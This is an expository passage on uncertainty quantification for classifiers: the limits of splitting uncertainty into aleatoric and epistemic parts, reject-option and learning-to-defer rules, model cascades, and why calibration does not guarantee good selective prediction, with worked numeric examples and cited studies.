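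Many papers evaluate measures of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty by using them to reject inputs and plotting the resulting curve. Hofman and colleagues call this "somewhat questionable", because neither component is the right score for that task. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could produce a poor curve.

### Labels determine the mean but not the spread

The rejection rule requires only the mean of the second-order distribution, whereas splitting total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts requires the whole distribution. This is a practical advantage because the usual kind of training data provides little information about the distribution beyond its mean.

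A single label for input A is class 1 with probability 0.7, and the learner assigns the same probability to class 1 for input B. A dataset with one label per input therefore fits the two beliefs equally well. Two independent labels for the same input would agree 58% of the time for A and always for B, which would distinguish the beliefs, but most datasets don't include repeated labels.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) describe the problem more generally in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. A statistician can estimate a coin's probability of heads by observing many tosses. Estimating a second-order distribution in the same way would require a sample of different probabilities of heads, which cannot exist because the coin has one fixed probability. The second-order distribution describes what the learner knows about the coin rather than a property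 of the coin itself.

Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output a second-order distribution directly. For classification, this is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter per label. The proportions of the parameters determine the mean, and a larger sum gives a narrower spread. Parameters of (0.7, 0.3), (7, 3) and (700, 300) all give a mean of 0.7 for class 1 but represent very different amounts of doubt.

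One of the two main ways to train such networks is to apply an ordinary loss to the mean of the predicted distribution. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove that this leaves the spread undetermined for Dirichlet distributions, because many of them have the same mean and therefore the same loss. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights, the predicted parameters varied widely from run to run.

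The other approach averages the loss over the predicted second-order distribution. With the usual losses, this average is never lower than the loss of the mean, so the network minimizes it by removing the spread altogether. Bengs and colleagues prove that the minimizer is a single point regardless of the amount of data. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the network predicts a heads probability of 0.7 with complete certainty, just as it does after 700 heads in 1,000.

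To prevent this collapse, developers add a penalty for moving away from a wide starting distribution. The strength of the penalty, λ, largely controls the spread of the learned second-order distribution. Bengs and colleagues simulated 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and measured this distribution's entropy, which would be about 10 bits if the distribution were uniform. The entropy was 0 bits for λ = 0.00001, 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and 4.9 for λ = 10. The results were nearly the same for a coin with a 5% chance of heads.

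*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) gives an exact formula for the distribution that this kind of training aims at. Its parameters are α₀ + η(x)/λ, where α₀ contains the parameters of the starting distribution and η(x) the true label probabilities. For true probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and a uniform starting distribution, which has parameters (1, 1), the formula gives:

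| λ | Parameters | Mean for class 1 | Standard deviation | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71, 31 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 8, 4 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.7, 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The standard deviation increases fivefold although the data are unchanged. A strong penalty also pulls the mean towards 0.5, which raises total uncertainty. But the formula pulls the mean towards equal probabilities in the same way for every input, so ranking inputs by their highest mean probability still gives the right order, and the user would only have to reset the threshold. There is no similar guarantee for the epistemic component, because its size depends on λ at least as much as on the learner's knowledge.

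*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same researchers as the coin simulations, concludes that there seems to be no loss that rewards honest second-order predictions the way logarithmic loss rewards honest label probabilities. It argues that learning a second-order distribution requires a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the learner reports. The distribution's spread may still be useful for tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues note that these tasks require only a relative measure of uncertainty, which may explain why evidential methods often do well on them.

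Exact Bayesian learning avoids the collapse but doesn't make the decomposition reliable. Bickford Smith and colleagues studied simple models whose posteriors they could calculate exactly. The standard entropy-based estimate of epistemic uncertainty is meant to predict how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, but it was often far off when the model had seen only a few examples. The estimate relies on future data simulated from the model, and the simulation is poor when the model has learned from little data. Total uncertainty doesn't require this simulation because it concerns only the next label.

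The mean also depends on the prior when data are scarce. With a uniform prior, 7 heads in 10 tosses give a mean of 0.67. With a prior equivalent to having already seen 10 heads and 10 tails, they give 0.57. But we can detect a bad mean from ordinary labels, without needing repeated ones. For example, if a model gives class 1 a probability of 0.7 on 1,000 inputs and only 500 of them belong to class 1, the model is wrong.

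### What the argument assumes

The proof requires the cost of abstaining to be the same whatever the true label probabilities are. If the cost varies with the true label, linearity still applies and the mean label probabilities are still enough, but the learner must compare total uncertainty with the average cost for that input instead of a constant. The spread around the mean matters when the goal is not linear in the label probabilities, as with regret, or when an expert's errors carry separate information about the label.

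Total uncertainty suffices for a single decision, but it may not when answering one input helps with later ones. Suppose that 1,000 inputs like B all depend on the same open question, so they all belong to class 1 or all to class 2. At a reject cost of 0.2, the rule abstains on every input, for a total cost of 200. If answering reveals the true label and abstaining doesn't, it is better to answer the first input, at an expected loss of 0.3, and use its label to answer the other 999 without error. For 1,000 inputs like A, this plan gains nothing because one input's label gives no information about the next.

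The grouping of errors can matter even without feedback. At a reject cost of 0.4, the learner answers all 1,000 inputs in both cases, with 300 expected errors. The actual number will be close to 300 for inputs like A, but either 0 or 1,000 for the linked inputs like B. A hospital or an insurer might reasonably care about that difference, which average loss does not reflect.

The rule is optimal according to the learner's own beliefs, expressed in its posterior. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that this optimality doesn't guarantee that the beliefs match reality, and that a model's uncertainty alone isn't enough to judge whether to trust the model. That requires testing it on outside data.

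Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, describes a condition on the posterior for two-class problems that makes its mean sufficient under the true label frequencies as well as under the model's beliefs. He calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all inputs to which it assigns the same second-order distribution, the share belonging to class 1 equals the mean of that distribution. He proves that the spread then adds no information about the label beyond the mean. A rejection rule that also used the spread therefore could not lower the average loss.

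A model can be calibrated in the ordinary sense even when the spread of its predicted probabilities helps to predict its errors. Suppose that a model gives its chosen class a mean probability of 0.7 on two equally large groups of inputs, and that it is right on 80% of the group with a narrow spread and 60% of the group with a wide one. It is calibrated on average because it is right on 70% of all the inputs, but it makes more errors where the spread is wide.

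Whether a model meets the stronger condition depends on how well its assumptions fit the data. Bayesian logistic regression, for example, separates classes with a straight boundary. In Hoarau's experiments, it was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on simulated data that suited such a boundary. On tasks made from CIFAR-10 photographs, which do not suit one, it was the second worst of the methods for which he considers the test appropriate.

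Franc and Paplham assume that the training examples and the new input come from the same process, and that this process belongs to the family of models the learner considers. Their formulas for specific losses also require that a new input without its label gives no information about the parameters. A picture of a horse given to a classifier trained on cats and dogs violates the first assumption. Both possible answers are wrong, so the expected zero-one loss is 1. But the classifier's total uncertainty under that loss can't exceed 0.5, because its predictive distribution divides all the probability between cats and dogs.

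## Goals for which total uncertainty is the wrong score

The argument for total uncertainty assumes that the system incurs the full loss of every answer and a fixed penalty whenever it abstains. If either assumption fails, a different score may be best. For example, inputs A and B both have a total uncertainty of 0.3, but it is all aleatoric for A and all epistemic for B. A user who cares about regret, or who can pass hard cases to an expert, has good reason to treat them differently.

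### Charging only for avoidable errors

Any system that predicts fair coin tosses is wrong half the time on average. Franc and Paplham propose a loss that leaves out such unavoidable errors. When the system answers, the loss is its regret, meaning its expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum, and when it abstains, the loss is a fixed value δ.

Regret is the system's loss minus the loss of the best informed predictor. The subtracted loss doesn't depend on the system's answer, so the best answer is the same as before. That answer's expected regret is the epistemic uncertainty. As with a fixed reject cost, the system should answer when the epistemic uncertainty is at most δ and abstain otherwise. Franc and Paplham call this the epistemic reject-option predictor.

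The expected regret is 0 for input A, so the rule answers at any δ. The expected regret is 0.3 for input B, so the rule abstains whenever δ is below 0.3.

The regret-based rule also changes a decision in the earlier regression example. At x = 0, where all the uncertainty comes from noise, the system abstained under the threshold on total uncertainty. Under the regret-based rule, it answers there at any δ, because no amount of training data would improve the prediction. At x = −8, where most of the uncertainty is about the slope, the system abstains under both rules unless their thresholds are very high.

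An answer with low regret can still be unsafe. The answer to input A is wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong diagnosis can harm a patient even if a better-informed model would have made the same mistake. The regret-based rule suits a different purpose, finding inputs for which the training data are insufficient.

Regret also depends heavily on the loss. Paplhám and colleagues give an example in which the true probability that a picture shows a cat is 90%, but a model estimates it at 55%. The regret is 0.29 nats under logarithmic loss and 0.245 under Brier loss, but zero under zero-one loss, because the model still predicts "cat".

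### Limits on both risk and regret

A user may want few errors overall and, in particular, few that a better-informed predictor would have avoided. Paplhám and colleagues consider a system that must answer as many inputs as possible while keeping both its selective risk and its average regret on the answered inputs below chosen caps. They prove that the best rule answers when

(1 − w) × aleatoric + w × epistemic ≤ threshold

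for some weight w between 1/2 and 1. A rule of the same form is best for a user who requires a certain coverage, caps the regret and wants the lowest risk, or who caps the risk and wants the lowest regret.

When the cap on regret is too loose to matter, w = 1/2. The score is then half the total uncertainty, which gives the same decisions as total uncertainty once the threshold is halved. When only the cap on regret matters, w = 1 and the score is epistemic uncertainty alone. The weight never falls below 1/2 because avoidable loss counts towards both risk and regret, while unavoidable loss counts only towards risk.

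Suppose that the inputs fall into three equally large groups:

| Group | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Score at w = 1/2 | Score at w = 2/3 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Q | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.100 | 0.117 | 0.15 |
| R | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.06 |

The system must answer a third of the inputs at the lowest possible risk, with an average regret of at most 0.06. Total uncertainty selects group Q, whose regret of 0.15 exceeds the limit. Epistemic uncertainty selects group P, which has no regret but a risk of 0.30. A weight of 2/3 selects group R, which has a risk of 0.22 and just meets the regret limit.

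The proof uses Lagrange multipliers, which put a price on each cap. Let μ be the price of a unit of risk and ν the price of a unit of regret, neither of them negative. Each answered input adds one unit of coverage and costs μ × total + ν × epistemic, so it is worth answering when that cost is at most 1. Since total uncertainty is the sum of the other two, the condition becomes

μ × aleatoric + (μ + ν) × epistemic ≤ 1

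Dividing both sides by 2μ + ν makes the weights sum to 1, with w = (μ + ν) ÷ (2μ + ν). A cap that isn't binding has a multiplier of zero. If ν is zero, w is 1/2, and if μ is zero, w is 1. The selective risk and regret are averages over the answered inputs, which complicates the argument because the number of answers isn't fixed in advance. Paplhám and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the coverage at its optimal value, which turns the caps on averages into caps on totals.

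The theorem concerns the true aleatoric and epistemic components, which a learner can only estimate. A weighted sum of two poor estimates may therefore do worse than a good estimate of total uncertainty. The theorem also assumes that ties are negligible. This often fails under zero-one loss, because regret is zero for every input on which the model predicts the truly most probable label. The best rule may then have to answer a random share of the tied inputs.

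### Deferring to an expert whose accuracy varies

When a system defers, the cost of not answering includes the expert's mistakes. Answering has an expected loss equal to total uncertainty. Deferring has an expected loss equal to the expert's chance of error on that input plus the cost of the hand-over, such as the expert's time. The system should therefore defer when

expert's error + hand-over cost < total uncertainty

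Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the version without a hand-over cost.

If the expert's error rate is the same for every input, deferring to the expert is equivalent to rejecting at a fixed cost. For example, if the expert errs on 10% of inputs of every kind and the hand-over cost is 0.1, the reject cost is 0.2. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) prove this equivalence in *Predict Responsibly* but argue that real decisions rarely meet its condition. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor who receives the uncertain cases is even worse at it, so the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

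If the expert knows the true label probabilities but has no further information about the input, the expert's error rate is the aleatoric uncertainty, which is 0.3 for input A and 0 for input B. With a hand-over cost of 0.1, the expected loss for A is 0.4 if the system defers and 0.3 if it answers, so it should answer. Deferring B has an expected loss of only 0.1, so the system should defer. Deferring to this expert always removes an amount of error equal to the epistemic uncertainty, so the deferral rule is identical to Franc and Paplham's rule with δ as the hand-over cost.

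*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the deferral cost introduced earlier, with a penalty α for an expert's error and a fixed fee β. With the fully informed expert, the system should then answer when

(1 − α) × aleatoric + epistemic ≤ β

The score is total uncertainty at α = 0 and epistemic uncertainty alone at α = 1. At α = 1/2, epistemic uncertainty counts twice as much as aleatoric uncertainty, which corresponds to w = 2/3 in the theorem of Paplhám and colleagues.

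Real experts may know less than the fully informed one, or they may have information the model lacks, such as a patient's history. Experts with such information may do better than the model even on input A. Neither kind of model uncertainty measures how well the expert will do, so the system needs data on the expert's decisions.

In learning to defer, Madras and colleagues train the model on the loss of the whole system, including the expert's errors on deferred inputs. One test was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. A simulated decision-maker had extra information about each defendant, but the researchers flipped its predictions 30% of the time for people below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The trained system learned to defer more often for older defendants, and at every deferral rate it was more accurate than a system trained with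 a fixed reject cost. Its best versions also beat both the model and the decision-maker alone. A simpler method that put thresholds on the model's output could not adapt its deferrals in this way, because the output didn't show which defendants the decision-maker judged badly.

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. Each training example needs the true label and the expert's answer. The loss falls as the network puts more probability on the true label and, when the expert was right, on "defer". At the optimum, the output for each label is its true probability divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's accuracy on that input, and the output for "defer" is q divided by 1 + q. If the most probable label has probability 0.7 and the expert is right 90% of the time, the two outputs are 0.37 and 0.47, so the system defers.

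They compared this joint method with training one network to predict the label and another to predict whether the expert is right, then deferring to whichever has higher confidence. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who were perfect on some classes and guessed on the rest, the joint method was about one percentage point more accurate on average. With only 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the gap grew to almost eight points (70.1% against 62.3%). Part of the advantage comes from using one network instead of two.

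Joint training can also change the classifier. If the label probabilities are known and the penalty for rejection is fixed, the best answer to an input doesn't depend on the rejection rule. But a classifier too simple to fit all the data may do better by concentrating on the inputs the expert handles badly. On simulated data with two groups of inputs, one of which the expert classified optimally, a jointly trained linear model was 6.4 points more accurate than the method with two separate models.

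Learning the expert's accuracy has a practical advantage over estimating regret. A record of the expert's past answers shows directly where the expert tends to be right, whereas ordinary labels don't show how much of the learner's doubt is epistemic.

### When the model's own confidence is enough

Many systems defer to a larger model instead of a person. In a cascade, a small model handles each input first and passes some on to the larger one. The usual rule is to pass on inputs for which the small model's confidence is low, regardless of how well the larger model will do. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that this rule gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferral rate if ranking the inputs by the small model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the larger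 model.

The rankings agree when the large model is equally accurate on all inputs, or when it makes half as many errors as the small model on every kind of input. In the second case, deferring halves the chance of error, so the inputs where the small model is most likely to be wrong still benefit most, and only the threshold has to change. With a penalty of 0.1 for deferring, the small model should defer when its chance of error exceeds 0.2.

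Jitkrittum and colleagues tested what happens when the rankings differ. On ImageNet, they trained the larger model on all the dog images and a varying fraction of the others. When it had all the images, considering its confidence as well as the small model's brought little benefit. When it had only 2% or 4% of the non-dog images, the benefit was large, because the usual rule, which considers only the small model's confidence, kept sending it non-dog images. In another test, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Both models were then equally poor on these classes, so deferring such images wasted computation. In a third test, some classes were rare in training but common in use, and the larger model handled these better.

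Running the large model to find out its confidence would defeat the purpose of a cascade. The researchers therefore trained a small additional network to predict, from the small model's label probabilities, whether the large model would do better. This worked better than using the small model's confidence alone in all three situations. However, the additional network can overfit, as it did when the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other images and its errors were harder to predict. If the large model's errors are unpredictable, the best guess is that they are equally likely on every input, so the decision again depends only on the small model's confidence.

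### Total uncertainty and the cost of the alternative

A defender of total uncertainty can reply that none of these examples removes it from the decision. In every case the system should answer when total uncertainty is at most the cost of the alternative:

| Goal or alternative | Cost to compare with total uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Abstain at a fixed cost | c |
| Limit regret | aleatoric uncertainty + δ |
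| Defer to an expert | expert's error + hand-over cost |

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) calls the comparison between a model's expected loss and an expert's "Chow's rule". On this view, the theory of total uncertainty still holds, and only the reject cost now varies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) instead presents the same comparison as a departure from Chow's rule, because the best system does not always defer where the model is most uncertain.

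The two descriptions agree on the mathematics. The defender is right that total uncertainty is the expected loss of answering, and that an estimate of epistemic uncertainty can't replace it in that role. But the stronger claim that a fixed threshold on total uncertainty is enough fails as soon as the cost of the alternative varies in a way that changes the ranking. Suppose that inputs A and B are equally common. The table gives the average cost per input if the system uses a threshold of 0.2:

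| What happens to rejected inputs | Threshold on total | Threshold on epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Fully informed expert, hand-over cost of 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

With a fixed penalty for rejection, the epistemic rule does worse because it answers input A. With the expert, the rule based on total uncertainty does worse because it incurs a penalty for getting help on input A that doesn't reduce the error. Raising its threshold above 0.3 would make it answer both inputs, for an average loss of 0.30, which is still worse than 0.25.

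Chow's cheque reader fits the fixed-cost description well if clerks take about the same time over every rejected character and almost never misread one. The Dutch screening scheme fits it less well, because radiologists also miss cancers. Its threshold on total uncertainty is the best rule only if the radiologists' advantage over the model is largest on the exams that are hardest for the model. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes a variant in which people have time for only a limited share of the cases. Under that limit, the radiologists should receive the exams on which they are expected to reduce the error most.

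Instead of acting immediately, some systems can take other steps, which reduce different kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives the example of a language model with an ambiguous request. Asking the user can reveal what they meant, while searching for more documents can't. But if the model lacks a fact that the user doesn't know either, asking won't help. Total uncertainty shows how much the system could lose by acting immediately, but not which step would help.

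A rule with the right form can still do badly if the system estimates its terms poorly. In an image classification test in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), a learned deferral model deferred mostly positive images, regardless of how well it classified them. Its accuracy on the remaining images fell as it deferred more, while accuracy rose with deferral for softmax confidence and two Bayesian methods. This measure doesn't include the expert's performance on the deferred images, so it can't show which combination of model and expert was better, but it shows that learned deferral can fail to find the model's errors.

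*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a compromise that needs no deferral training. The method uses the model's uncertainty to determine which labels remain plausible for an input, then uses a small set of past assessments to identify the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. On two datasets with several experts, it matched or beat learned deferral when data were scarce, using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

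## Why calibrated confidence can still reject the wrong inputs

A threshold on total uncertainty works well only if the estimate is accurate for each input. Developers usually check calibration instead, because they can measure it with ordinary labelled data. But a calibrated model can still give easy and hard inputs the same confidence, and then no threshold can separate them.

### Calibration, correct probabilities and correct ranking

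Suppose a model gives every input a confidence of 0.8. It is right on 95% of the easy half of the inputs and 65% of the hard half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is calibrated. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.25, Chow's rule accepts every input with a confidence of at least 0.75. The model therefore answers everything, at an average loss of 0.20. The best rule accepts the easy inputs, at an expected loss of 0.05, and rejects the hard ones, at a loss of 0.25, for an average of 0.15.

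The table compares this model with two others that predict the same labels but give different confidences.

| Confidence on easy and hard inputs | Calibrated | Ranks easy inputs first | Average loss at c = 0.25 | Selective risk at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.65 | yes | yes | 0.15 | 5% |
| 0.80, 0.80 | yes | no | 0.20 | 20% |
| 0.99, 0.90 | no | yes | 0.20 | 5% |

A model is guaranteed to make Chow's decision at every reject cost only if its probabilities are correct for each input. If the user fixes the coverage instead, the model only needs to rank the inputs correctly. The overconfident model in the last row does as well as the correct one at 50% coverage, but at a reject cost of 0.25 it answers the hard inputs when it should abstain.

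Calibration has some value for the decision because a calibrated model's answers at confidence s have an average loss of 1 − s. Comparing 1 − s with c is therefore the best rule for anyone who sees only the confidence. In the example, the user correctly expects an average loss of 0.20 but doesn't know that 0.15 is possible.

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) give a more extreme example with two models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model A is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95, so it is calibrated. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Model B is badly calibrated, but an investor who ignores its predictions with a confidence of 0.4 never acts on a wrong one.

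Which model is better depends on the reject cost c. Model B abstains on 60% of inputs, for an average loss of 0.6c, while model A has an average loss of 0.05 if it answers everything. Model B is better only when c is below about 0.083.

The definition of calibration used so far covers only the predicted label, which is enough for zero-one loss but not when different errors have different losses. Suppose a model predicts "healthy" and "disease" equally often, always with a confidence of 0.98, and is right on 96% of the "healthy" predictions and all of the "disease" ones. It is calibrated by this definition. With the earlier losses of 10 for a missed disease and 0.2 for abstaining, it answers "healthy" even though the actual expected loss is 0.4, twice the loss for abstaining.

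### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study how inputs with the same confidence differ. For example, a calibrated classifier might assign a 60% risk of cancer to everyone in a group, when the cancer rate is 100% in one half of the group and 20% in the other.

They use an existing decomposition of the loss of a probability estimate. For the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

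expected squared error = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss is the average squared difference between each confidence and the accuracy at that confidence. The grouping loss is the average variance of the true probability of being right among inputs with the same confidence. The irreducible loss would remain even if every input had the correct confidence. The three models in the first table have these values:

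| Confidence on easy and hard inputs | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 |
| 0.80, 0.80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.1600 |
| 0.99, 0.90 | 0.0321 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1696 |

Regret under squared error is the sum of the calibration and grouping losses. It is lower for the model with constant confidence than for the overconfident one, although only the overconfident model gives easy inputs higher confidence than hard ones. A developer who chose between them by squared error would pick the constant-confidence model, which has the worse risk-coverage curve.

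Grouping loss affects Chow's decision only if the true probabilities lie on both sides of the threshold. At a reject cost of 0.4, both kinds of input are worth answering, and at 0.04 neither is, so a constant confidence of 0.8 does no harm. At reject costs between 0.05 and 0.35, the best rule answers one kind and rejects the other. The extra loss from treating them alike is largest at a reject cost of 0.2, where it is 0.075 per input.

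Measuring grouping loss would require the true probability for each input, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead estimate a lower bound from ordinary labels. They take inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions according to their features, and compare the accuracy in each region. If inputs with a confidence of 0.7 fall into two equal regions with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that confidence is at least 0.01. The estimate misses any variation within a region. Pooling inputs with slightly different confidences also creates some variation, so the method subtracts an estimate of it. The method detected grouping loss in pretrained vision and language networks, notably on shifted data.

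### What recalibration can change

Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence using held-out labelled data. Many methods pass the confidence through an increasing function, which keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence. At any given coverage, the model therefore answers the same inputs as before, and the risk-coverage curve does not change.

Recalibration can still improve decisions at a stated reject cost. For the overconfident model, it would map 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.65. At c = 0.25 the model would then abstain on the hard inputs, and its average loss would fall from 0.20 to 0.15. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 without recalibrating would have the same effect. No function of the confidence can help the model whose confidence is always 0.8.

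Some recalibration methods lose information. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, advise against histogram binning, which replaces all confidences in a range with a single value. This can improve calibration, but inputs that the model could previously rank become tied, so it has to choose among them at random.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number T before the softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, while the predicted label stays the same. If g_j is the difference between the highest raw score and the score of another label j, the confidence becomes

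confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−g_j ÷ T))

With two labels there is only one difference, and a larger difference means higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more labels, a change of temperature can reorder the inputs, as in this example from Rabanser and Papernot:

| Input | Raw scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 2 | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

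Input 2 has one very close rival label and one distant one, while both rivals of input 1 are moderately close. At a low temperature, the closest rival dominates the sum, so input 1 has the higher confidence. A high temperature gives more weight to the distant labels, which raises input 2's confidence relative to input 1's.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. But two inputs change places if the temperature at which they are equal lies anywhere between 1 and the one the developer chooses, which is a much weaker condition than being equal at the chosen temperature. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, and there are more ways for it to happen with 1,000 labels than with three.

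### The gap to a perfect ranking

A perfect ranking puts every right answer before every wrong one. With this ranking, a classifier with 70% accuracy could answer 70% of inputs without error. At 80% coverage, its accuracy would be 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or 87.5%. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the difference between this ideal accuracy and the actual accuracy at the same coverage. For the ten images in the opening example, the gap is 20 percentage points at 50% coverage and 12.5 at 80%. The area under the gap is the excess AURC, which for those images is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088.

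They prove an upper bound on the gap with five terms:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Label noise | the error rate of the best possible predictor on the answered inputs |
| Model limits | how much worse the model's labels are than the best predictor's on those inputs |
| Ranking error | the accuracy lost by answering these inputs instead of an equal number on which the model is most likely to be right |
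| Sampling error | the uncertainty from measuring the gap on n test inputs, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n |
| Remainder | imperfect training, distribution shift, an inaccurate threshold and tied scores |

Perfect ranking in this sense is usually impossible, because it would require knowing the outcome of each case that depends on chance. The ranking error uses a more realistic standard, which ranks inputs by the true probability that the prediction is correct.

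The terms of the bound can overlap, so their sum can exceed the gap. Suppose the model with constant confidence always predicts the most probable label and operates at 50% coverage. It answers a random half of the inputs with 80% accuracy, while the ideal is 100%, so the gap is 0.20. The label noise on those inputs is 0.20 and the ranking error is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, so the bound is 0.35. The bound counts the noise on hard inputs twice, as label noise and as ranking error. An exact division would attribute 0.05 to the noise that remains under the best order and 0.15 to ranking. The bound is therefore more useful for listing the causes of the gap than for dividing the gap among them.

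Rabanser and Papernot varied these causes one at a time. On simulated data with two interlocking classes, the gap grew as they added noise and shrank when they replaced a linear model with a small neural network. Larger networks also had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100 and on Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 types of car.

Temperature scaling improved calibration in these tests but left the gap almost unchanged. For the smallest network on Stanford Cars, Rabanser reports that expected calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.025, while the area under the gap went from 0.176 to 0.177. An ensemble of five such networks reduced the area to 0.159, but part of that reduction may come from the ensemble predicting different labels than a single network, rather than from better ranking.

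The researchers also tested two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's family of language models, on multiple-choice questions about school science (ARC-Challenge) and many academic and professional subjects (MMLU).

| Model | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge gap area | MMLU accuracy | MMLU gap area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 56.2% | 0.114 | 59.6% | 0.107 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 68.9% | 0.091 | 74.5% | 0.082 |

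The larger model had the smaller gap on both tests. However, Galil and colleagues show that excess AURC is still sensitive to accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from ranking. For the smaller model, the gap area was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions classed as easiest and 0.316 on the quarter classed as noisiest. Rabanser and Papernot attribute this difference to label noise. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed, and people and models may also disagree about a hard question with a definite answer.

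Another experiment tested whether a network contains information about its errors that its confidence leaves out. The researchers trained a small second network to predict errors from the main network's internal features, and compared its squared error with the confidence's squared error. In the example with easy and hard inputs, a predictor that could tell them apart would have a squared error 0.0225 lower than the constant confidence, and this difference is exactly the grouping loss.

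On CIFAR-10, the additional network gained almost nothing. On CIFAR-100, it improved considerably on the confidence of an ordinary network, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all on that of an ensemble. On Stanford Cars, the ensemble's confidence was the only one it improved little on. These results support the view that ordinary confidence misses usable information on harder tasks. A failure to improve on the confidence is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the information may be absent from the features the additional network uses or too hard for a small network to extract.

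### Conflicting results on whether calibration helps

In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that most popular calibration methods are useless or harmful for detecting errors, but Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improves selective prediction, often greatly. Both groups measured ranking by AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

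The largest harms in the study by Zhu and colleagues came from methods that change how the network learns. Mixup trains it on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing replaces the target of 100% for the correct label with a slightly lower one. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer network and three training runs per method, the average results were:

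| Training method | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.0099 |
| Focal loss | 90.7% | 0.0107 |
| Mixup | 86.9% | 0.0151 |
| Label smoothing | 81.9% | 0.0245 |

Mixup reduced the expected calibration error from 4.14% to 2.97%. Focal loss reduced it more, to 1.60%, while hardly affecting the ranking, which suggests that the harm comes from particular training methods rather than from calibration itself. Zhu and colleagues found that label smoothing made the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap more. A method can match average confidence to accuracy by lowering the confidence of right answers as well as wrong ones, which makes errors harder to pick out.

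On CIFAR-100, however, mixup slightly improved (lowered) the AURC for three of the four networks, apparently because it also made them more accurate. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), found similar harm from many methods for detecting inputs from unfamiliar classes.

Studies disagree less about temperature scaling itself. Zhu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on held-out data made error detection slightly worse, and that even the best temperature for the test set improved it negligibly. Galil and colleagues applied the method to 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Those that became better at ranking their predictions by confidence tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse.

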